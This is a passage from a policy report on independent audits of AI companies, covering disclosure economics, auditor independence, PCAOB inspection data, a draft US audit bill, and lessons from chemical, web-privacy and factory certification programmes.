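In theory, a company might not be able to gain by hiding a bad result. Two economists published this argument in 1981, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose AI companies' audit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers pay more for a higher expected score. If no company publishes its score, buyers assume each one has the average score of 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Once they do, buyers assume the silent companies average 25, so every company between 25 and 50 gains by publishing too. The average for the rest falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst companies have no reason to publish. Buyers can then treat silence as the lowest possible score, even if no law requires disclosure.

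The argument works only if buyers know that the company has a score, the company can't falsify it, publishing it costs nothing, and buyers reason this way. Voluntary AI audits often fail these conditions.

Buyers may not know whether a silent company has had an audit at all, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that half of the companies have no audit, and that these are as secure on average as the rest. If audited companies hide every score below some cutoff x, then out of 100 companies the silent ones are 50 without an audit, averaging 50, and x/2 with a hidden score, averaging x/2. At the cutoff, a company does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so x must equal the average of the whole silent group:

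x = (50 × 50 + x/2 × x/2) / (50 + x/2), which gives x ≈ 41.

Every audited company with a score below 41 therefore does better by staying silent, because buyers can't tell it from a company that never had an audit. Deadlines make it harder to hide a low score this way. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, so buyers will have reason to think that a silent signatory has at least started an audit. Buyers could infer more from silence if there were also a deadline for finishing the audit.

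Publishing can also hurt a company if the report helps attackers or competitors. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing 15 points for every company, and that all of them have scores again. A company with score x then publishes only if x − 15 is more than x/2, the average score of the companies below it, so x must be more than 30. Companies with lower scores don't publish, so buyers can't distinguish one that scored 28 from one that scored 2.

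Even when all the other conditions hold, readers may be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and could reveal it or keep quiet, and another had to guess it. The guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, so players with low numbers gained by hiding them. A buyer who hears nothing about an AI company's audit should probably ask whether one took place before assuming the best or the worst.

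### Why a certifier may reveal very little

A certifier can also earn more by withholding information, even if it never lies. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) shows this for a single certifier that can measure quality perfectly and decides both its fee and what to publish.

Suppose that companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a company earns $1 million for each point buyers expect it to have, and that buyers assume a company without a certificate scores zero. If the certifier publishes every score, a company will pay only if its score is higher than the fee in millions of dollars. The certifier earns the most by charging $50 million, which half the companies pay, for an average of $25 million across all companies.

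If the certifier instead gives every applicant the same certificate and publishes no scores, buyers assume that a certified company has the average score of 50. The certifier can then charge just under $50 million, and every company pays, even one that scored 5, because a company without a certificate would earn nothing. The certifier makes almost twice as much, and buyers don't learn which companies are better.

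When some products are so bad that buyers are better off without them, the certifier in Lizzeri's model sets a minimum standard and reveals only who meets it. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Real certifiers make mistakes, care about their reputations and have customers who ask questions, so the model doesn't predict what any AI auditor will do. But it shows that a simple pass mark can be the most profitable product to sell, which gives buyers a reason to insist on findings.

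### Do published findings help attackers?

The most serious objection to publishing findings is that thieves can read them. If finding 4 had been published before 5 August, an attacker would have known which account to target. Even after the fix, a detailed report could help a foreign intelligence service understand how the company stores its weights. The list of routes that the auditor did not test might be more useful to a thief than the findings. But thieves may discover a flaw without help, and secrecy also protects a company that never fixes it.

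Delaying publication lets the company fix a flaw before the details come out. Trail of Bits finished its main review of the WhatsApp system on 28 February 2025 and checked the fixes in April and May, about three months before publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began disclosing the product's name and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw.

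An AI auditor could do the same by publishing the number and severity of its findings immediately and the details on a fixed date. Otherwise, a company could delay publication for as long as it left the problem unfixed. Some fixes, such as moving model weights to a new building, may take years, so the auditor would sometimes have to withhold details for longer. Until the details are published, outsiders can't check whether the auditor rated the flaws correctly or whether the fixes work.

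Hess and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement for the WhatsApp system's software, which Meta had promised to publish for outside researchers. They wanted Meta to commit to a maximum delay in publishing it and, if security reasons prevented timely release, to have an independent reviewer examine the changes and publicly attest to the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The auditor would attest that the company's summary was fair. OpenAI has its own rules on redaction and attestation for outside assessors. Nuclear operators also keep their reviews of each other's plants confidential.

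This arrangement gives the details to people who can act on them, but outsiders can't check that the summary is fair or that anyone has acted. The FTC was entitled to the full assessments of Facebook it had ordered, yet Facebook passed three of them before the rules changed.

Public summaries can safely include more than a conclusion. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a web page about the review, lists the titles and severities of all 28 findings. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the page that introduces the other review, describes the system and the review effort but none of the findings. Once a company has fixed its most serious flaws, a list of titles gives attackers little help and lets customers ask about particular problems.

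The auditor can publish most of the report, explain each redaction, and state whether it affects the conclusions. For finding 4, the note might read, "At the company's request we removed the names of two storage systems. This does not affect our adverse conclusion." If the company wants the whole finding removed, the auditor should still give its severity and retest result, and keep its number so that readers can see that a finding was withheld.

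Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration when the company and the auditor disagree about what to redact from the public report. Readers still have to trust the auditor's judgment that the redacted details would not have changed their minds. They can't check that judgment, so a redaction that affects the conclusion should come with a warning that the public version doesn't fully support that conclusion.

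## Reviewers: who chooses, pays and checks them

Readers who get only part of an audit report depend on the person who saw the rest. That person must be competent enough to find a problem and independent enough to report it, meaning nobody can reward or punish them for what they write.

Skill and independence are separate qualities in a reviewer. In the invented audit of model M, a reviewer who knew little about storage systems might never have tried to copy a dummy file through the shared administrator account. Training helps with that problem, but not with a skilled reviewer's fear of losing the contract. Such a reviewer might have copied the file, then accepted the company's argument that it had vetted all three engineers and rated the finding Low.

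### How a reviewer loses independence

A company that hires its own auditor can influence it without offering a bribe, for example by talking to several auditors and choosing the one that seems easiest to satisfy. Auditors who notice this can see that a reputation for strictness loses them work.

The company also pays the auditor, so it can delay payment or dispute the fee if it dislikes a draft report. Even an auditor who has been paid in full will usually want next year's contract, which is a reason to keep the company happy.

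The need for access also puts pressure on reviewers. Evaluators build their reputations by testing the newest models, and the company decides who gets to test them before release. If a reviewer embarrasses the company, the company may let a competing reviewer test the next model first.

Finally, the company may buy other services from its auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other work. Andersen would have risked losing both fees if it had refused to approve Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed the next year, after its accounts turned out to have hidden large debts.

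### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The effect of these pressures on what auditors write is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) solved this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by having someone else repeat the auditors' measurements.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler fumes and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost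 about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
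- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at factories still under the old system. The table compares their readings with the auditors'.

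| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| According to the repeat checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. The old system's auditors were especially unreliable about soot and dust. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a made-up figure would look plausible.

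Incompetence can't explain these results, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the factories in the new system.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the improvement, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's behavior. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to honest reports when they expected the regulator to act on them. An AI company has less to fear from an honest audit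 report if the report goes only to its own directors.

The size of the drop in pollution is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system strongly affected the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they could not separate the effects of each. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

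Security is harder to recheck than wastewater quality because the company may fix a flaw between tests. A second team could still repeat some of the work on model M. It could draw its own sample of transfers from the log, or try to move another dummy file.

### What predicts how much a factory auditor reports

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labour, unpaid wages or blocked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for differences such as the number of auditors and the number of earlier audits.

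| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
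| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each additional year made less difference.

This study's main weakness is that nobody knows how many violations there really were, so a team that recorded fewer may have missed some or ignored trivial ones. The study also wasn't an experiment, but the auditing company assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely that certain kinds of auditor went to the worst factories.

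Auditors recorded about 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. That seems small beside the results from Gujarat, though the two studies measured different things and the figures aren't directly comparable. One possible explanation is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, even when the factories paid, so the auditing company still had to satisfy a customer who had reason to want the truth. In Gujarat the factory both chose the auditor and paid the fee. If this explanation is right, the power to hire and dismiss an auditor matters more than who pays.

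Training and the choice of team are easier to change than the payment system. Managers at several auditing companies told Short and colleagues that they chose teams mostly by availability and language, and few of them worried about sending the same people back. An AI company's customers could ask for a trained team with at least one new member each year, whoever pays for the audit.

### How the United States changed financial auditing after Enron

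After Enron, the United States let companies keep paying their auditors but added controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, so the managers who prepare the accounts can no longer dismiss the auditor. A company that changes its auditor must publicly announce the change and disclose certain recent disagreements with the former auditor, who must state whether it agrees with the company's statement.

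**Other services.** The act bans auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. The directors may still approve other services, such as tax advice. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a firm from designing a company's access controls and then auditing them.

The partner who leads a company's financial audit has to hand it over after five years, but the firm can stay. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change firms too. Congress did not require it. New auditors have to learn how the company works, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that directors who chair audit committees told the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors, that they value continuity in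 the audit team. The factory study suggests that continuity can make auditors less strict. At an AI company, rotation also increases the number of people who know how the company protects its weights, so replacing part of the team each year may be better than replacing all of it.

**A named lead partner.** Since 2017, audit firms have had to file a public form naming the partner in charge of each public company's audit. Investors can look up which other audits that partner has led, so if the partner's clients keep having to correct their accounts, they can trace the pattern to the partner and not just the firm. AI auditors could name their lead reviewers too. If publishing the name might make a reviewer a target for spies, the AI company's directors and a regulator should at least know it.

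**Inspection and penalties.** The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies and once every three years if they audit fewer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

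### An 8 percent deficiency rate

PCAOB inspectors select completed audits and examine the evidence behind them. They list an audit in Part I.A of their report if they think the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table shows how often this happened at the four largest US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

| Year of inspection | Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
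|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The 2025 results came out on 13 August 2026. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports deficiency rates of 5 percent at both Deloitte and EY, 9 percent at PwC and 13 percent at KPMG, but 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton, the next two firms in the inspections. For all inspected firms together, the PCAOB reported a rate of 46 percent for 2023 and 39 percent for 2024. A staff report in October 2026 found that audit quality had kept improving in 2025 across a broad range of firms, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). The auditors of brokerage firms did much worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to *Majority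 of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

Inspectors often select audits that look risky, so the 8 percent does not mean that 8 percent of all these firms' audits are deficient. It also doesn't mean that 8 percent of the accounts were wrong, since a company's figures can be right even if its auditor did too little work. The Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry body, also warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the inspections are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

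The rate could also have fallen because inspectors became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that improvement would normally slow as the rate approached zero, but here it sped up. The better results coincided with a mostly new board and a reorganised inspection programme, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

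If inspectors never flag a sound audit, the published rate is the share of inspected audits that are deficient multiplied by the chance that an inspector flags a deficient one. Suppose 25 percent of the audits were deficient in 2024 and inspectors flagged 80 percent of those, which gives the published 20 percent. The rate would fall to 8 percent if the share of deficient audits fell to 10 percent and inspectors still flagged 80 percent of them (0.10 × 0.80). It would also fall to 8 percent if the share stayed at 25 percent and inspectors flagged only 32 percent of the deficient audits (0.25 × 0.32).

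Some of the improvement is probably real. The rate had already started to fall in 2024, under the previous leadership, and inspectors still found serious deficiencies in a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton. To find out how much is real, somebody would have to reinspect a sample of the same audits using the old methods.

Penalties also fell. The PCAOB and the SEC started 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, and total fines dropped by 66 percent to $17.9 million, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). The PCAOB completed 28 cases about audits in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five in the rest of the year, as Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) shows.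 An overseer's strictness can change quickly with its leadership, and an overseer of AI auditors would have the same weakness.

Still, people who rely on financial audits have inspection results to argue about. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for reviews of AI companies.

### A small circle of AI reviewers

Few people outside the AI companies know how to test an advanced model, and many of them have worked at one of these companies or know people there. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of its examples is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. A lead investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR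 said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Banning everyone with a connection would indeed exclude many of the people most likely to find a problem. It would be more practical to bar reviewers from examining a company where they or a close relative have recently worked, and to disclose any remaining ties in the report. The rule should also cover shares, because a reviewer who left Anthropic with shares would gain if Anthropic did well, and perhaps also if OpenAI did badly.

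More reviewers are available to test protections against the theft of model weights. Ordinary security firms know how to test access rules, logs and storage systems, and many of their staff have never worked at an AI company. A team could combine these staff with a few specialists in AI models. Finding people who can imitate an attack by a foreign intelligence service is harder.

METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, but companies have given it free model access and computing credits for running tests. Credits are less tempting than cash because a reviewer can't spend them on salaries, and without them a small nonprofit might not be able to afford thorough tests. But they can still create dependence. If a reviewer has $3 million in donations and gets $1 million in credits from the company it is reviewing, that company can take away a quarter of its resources.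 The audit report should therefore state the value of any credits, as it would a fee.

### Other ways to choose and pay an auditor

| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's managers | The company | Quick to arrange | Managers can replace an auditor they dislike |
| The company's independent directors | The company | The managers under examination don't control the contract | The directors may also want good news |
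| An outside body, at random from an approved list | A fund that all developers pay into | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | Somebody has to set up and run the body |
| An insurer or large customer | The insurer or customer | It loses money if the audit misses something | It may ignore harm to other people |
| The auditor itself, with the company's consent | Donors | The company pays no fee | The company still controls access, and donations may stop |

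Credit ratings offer some evidence that payment affects judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree that companies would pay upfront for their ratings. An AI company could likewise pay its auditor before the work begins, so that the company can't withhold the fee over a bad result, though the auditor would still want to be hired again.

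Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, says insurers could become an important source of demand for audits (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). An insurer that covers an AI company's losses has a reason to want strict audits. But it might owe nothing to a hospital attacked with the company's stolen model weights, so it might not pay for the tests that would protect the hospital.

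Auditors also need to disclose donor funding. Brundage's institute, AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million when it launched. Its donors include AIUC, which certifies AI agents, and employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage describes as wanting more accountability. He may well be right, but readers need the names of an auditor's large donors to judge for themselves.

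### Accreditation and an overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A firm might qualify to examine information security but not to test whether a model helps people build weapons. If no single firm has all the skills for an audit, several could work together. Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

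Accreditation mostly shows that a firm was competent when it applied. To check firms' later work, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer, modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which test or certify AI systems, so some of them have an interest in who qualifies. OpenAI has its own conflict-of-interest rules for outside assessors, but a company's rules can't replace those of an overseer it doesn't control.

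The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would turn some of these ideas into law. It would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of the law taking effect, and to have an audit every six months. The requirements would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model above a set amount of computing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors.

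The draft deals with several of the pressures on auditors:

- Applicants for a licence would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, and licensed auditors would have to report their sources of funding.
- Developers would have to give auditors prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the report would have to describe any material limit on that access.
- The lead partner would sign the report and certify that it was accurate and that the auditor was qualified and had no conflicts of interest.
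- The Center would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risks acceptably.

The developer would still choose its own auditor, and the draft creates no central fund to pay for audits. The Center could order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, similar to the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the draft doesn't require that a different auditor do them. The full reports would go to the Center and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

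The draft also protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small firms might refuse the work, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad removes one of the main reasons to be careful. Brundage and colleagues want to protect auditors only if they follow established best practices. Under the draft, a careless auditor would mainly risk losing its licence, since the fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to developers. The whole arrangement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

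### Can company-paid audits work?

An auditor who depends on a client's fees may still report honestly if dishonesty would cost more. Suppose an adverse report raises the chance of losing a client by 40 percentage points, and the client is worth $5 million to the auditor over the next few years. Honesty then costs the auditor $2 million on average. Suppose also that a softened report has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, which would destroy the rest of the auditor's business. A large firm with $100 million of other business would lose $5 million on average by softening the report, so it does better to report honestly. A small firm with $10 million of other business would lose only $500,000 on average, so it does better to soften the report.

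The small firm would have a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of exposure rose above 20 percent. Inspections and repeat checks could raise it that far. A contract that the company can't cancel for several years would also help, because the auditor would be less likely to lose its client over an adverse report.

This is a reason to prefer large, established firms, although they may know less about AI. The market has few clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor that specialises in frontier developers could lose a large part of its income by offending one of them.

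Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can keep auditors honest, especially in markets with only a few large audit firms, and they found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more. But they note that in the United States, reputation was not enough to keep reporting reliable without oversight. They also think it makes sense to assign an auditor for longer than a year when the auditor needs time to learn the client's business, as in financial auditing. The same probably applies to audits of AI companies.

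Company-paid audits can start now, a practical advantage because the accord's hiring deadline is close and no central body exists to assign or pay auditors. Even so, the companies could let their independent directors choose the auditor, sign a multi-year contract, buy nothing else from the auditor's firm, and publish their reasons if they dismiss the auditor. They could also pay for a second team, chosen by someone else, to repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. If repeating a test costs about as much as running it the first time, this would add roughly $200,000 to a $1 million audit.

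## How voluntary assurance has worked in other industries

Rules about who hires and checks an auditor are only one part of a voluntary assurance system. Older systems in chemicals, web privacy, clothing, nuclear power and internet security give some idea of which parts matter most. The evidence is stronger for chemicals and web privacy, where researchers have compared companies that took part with companies that did not. For the other industries, conclusions about cause are mostly inferred from what happened before and after.

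### Responsible Care and chemical pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

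Members promised to follow six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not cover the results companies achieved. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste but let each company decide how much to reduce and how, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, though it had never expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

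Outsiders could still measure pollution, because US law requires larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year and the government publishes the figures. King and Lenox used these figures to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

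Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members. Some may have joined to deflect criticism and others because they needed help, or members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies.

In the simpler comparison, members also cleaned up more slowly than non-members after 1990. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' cleanup, but it gives no sign that the programme helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions could easily have concluded that the programme was working.

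In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of joining from differences between companies that join and those that don't. They looked for factors that make a company more likely to join but shouldn't directly change pollution at a particular plant. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might give Dow a reason to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana.

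By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants in the study was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline.

The method fails if plants share what they learn, because Dow, for example, might then apply an improvement from a New Jersey plant at one in Louisiana. The size of the effect also depends on the details of the analysis. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger with fewer plants, found no average reduction in pollution per unit of plant size, and found an increase only in some calculations. It is fairly safe to conclude that the programme did not reduce pollution, but less safe to conclude that it made pollution worse.

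By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* notes that outside certification became compulsory for all members in 2005. The pollution figures in both studies end before then, so they can't show whether certification helped. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. If the report is right, public emissions data did more to change Responsible Care than a decade of signed self-assessments.

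### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal they could display if they met its privacy requirements. It relied mainly on the sites' own accounts of their practices and on complaints from users.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer, using about half a million of the most popular websites. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited sites, entered a new email address in each form it found, and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal.

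| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is useful only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. Here 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. A shopper who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less for displaying the seal.

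Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that had forms or downloads, and those with TRUSTe's seal still did significantly worse. He did this because sites that pay for a seal might be more complicated, with more forms and downloads that could fail a test.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. Its result looks good, with only three bad sites among its members, but the number is small. If members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have been bad, with roughly a 7 percent chance of finding three or fewer. The stricter seal also sold poorly, with only 631 certificates issued. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and eventually closed the programme to new ones.

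TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings in a reply to an early version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because a site might improve its privacy policy to get the seal and still send hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, measured which sites held the seal, not whether getting it made them better or worse. The finding still matters to shoppers, who probably didn't read the rules and took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

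TRUSTe rarely punished the sites it certified. It had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 required a site to change anything. In 2014 the FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, and the FTC (2015) finalized an order forbidding it to misrepresent how it certifies companies.

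### A certified factory in Karachi

On 20 August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions written by the New York nonprofit Social Accountability International. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people. Many could not get out because the doors were locked, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the windows on the upper floor had bars.

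The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012) traced how the factory got its certificate. A nonprofit's affiliate licensed RINA, which had a Pakistani partner do the inspection. Industry officials said RINA never sent its own staff to Karachi. The partner's inspections led to 118 certificates in Pakistan between 2007 and 2012, while a larger rival awarded 46 in twice the time. English monitors reported that this looked suspicious, but the affiliate only increased its oversight.

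The Pakistani government also subsidised certification, but paid the full amount only if the factory passed. In 2011, the nonprofit warned its three licensed firms not to accept the money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped accepting it, but RINA's partner did not.

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited but no longer did by the time of the fire. That is possible, since a manager can unlock a door for an inspector and lock it again afterwards. One supervisor said managers put up first-aid boxes before visits and then took them away.

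But another inspector, working for a possible customer, visited in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, the month RINA's partner finished its inspection. He found a locked fire exit every time. Employees also told him that they had never had the safety training described in forms with their signatures on them. He recalled that when he confronted the owners, they said they had their certificate and did not care whether he passed them.

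The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, also relied on audits. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says an independent firm audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings were left. The last audit was in December 2011. The factory may have fixed its problems, or it may have learned how to pass the audits.

RINA refused to release its report, which would show what its partner wrote about the exits, and said this was for legal reasons (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). When survivors' groups complained to the Italian government office that handles disputes about international business conduct, RINA also refused to allow publication of the mediator's report (Italy National Contact Point, 2020). The office recommended that RINA carry out checks suited to the risks when it works in dangerous industries, and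 that it make a "humanitarian gesture" without admitting liability.

The nonprofit stopped RINA from issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan three months after the fire, and the standard's fire rules became stricter. Nobody has established who, if anyone, started the fire. A court sentenced two men to death for arson in 2020, but Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). The audit should have caught the locked exits regardless of how the fire started.

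The fire shows that a respected certificate could be based on an inspection by a firm with a financial reason to pass the factory, and that this could continue after several people had warned about it. One fire can't show how often SA8000 audits miss such hazards.

### The Bangladesh Accord

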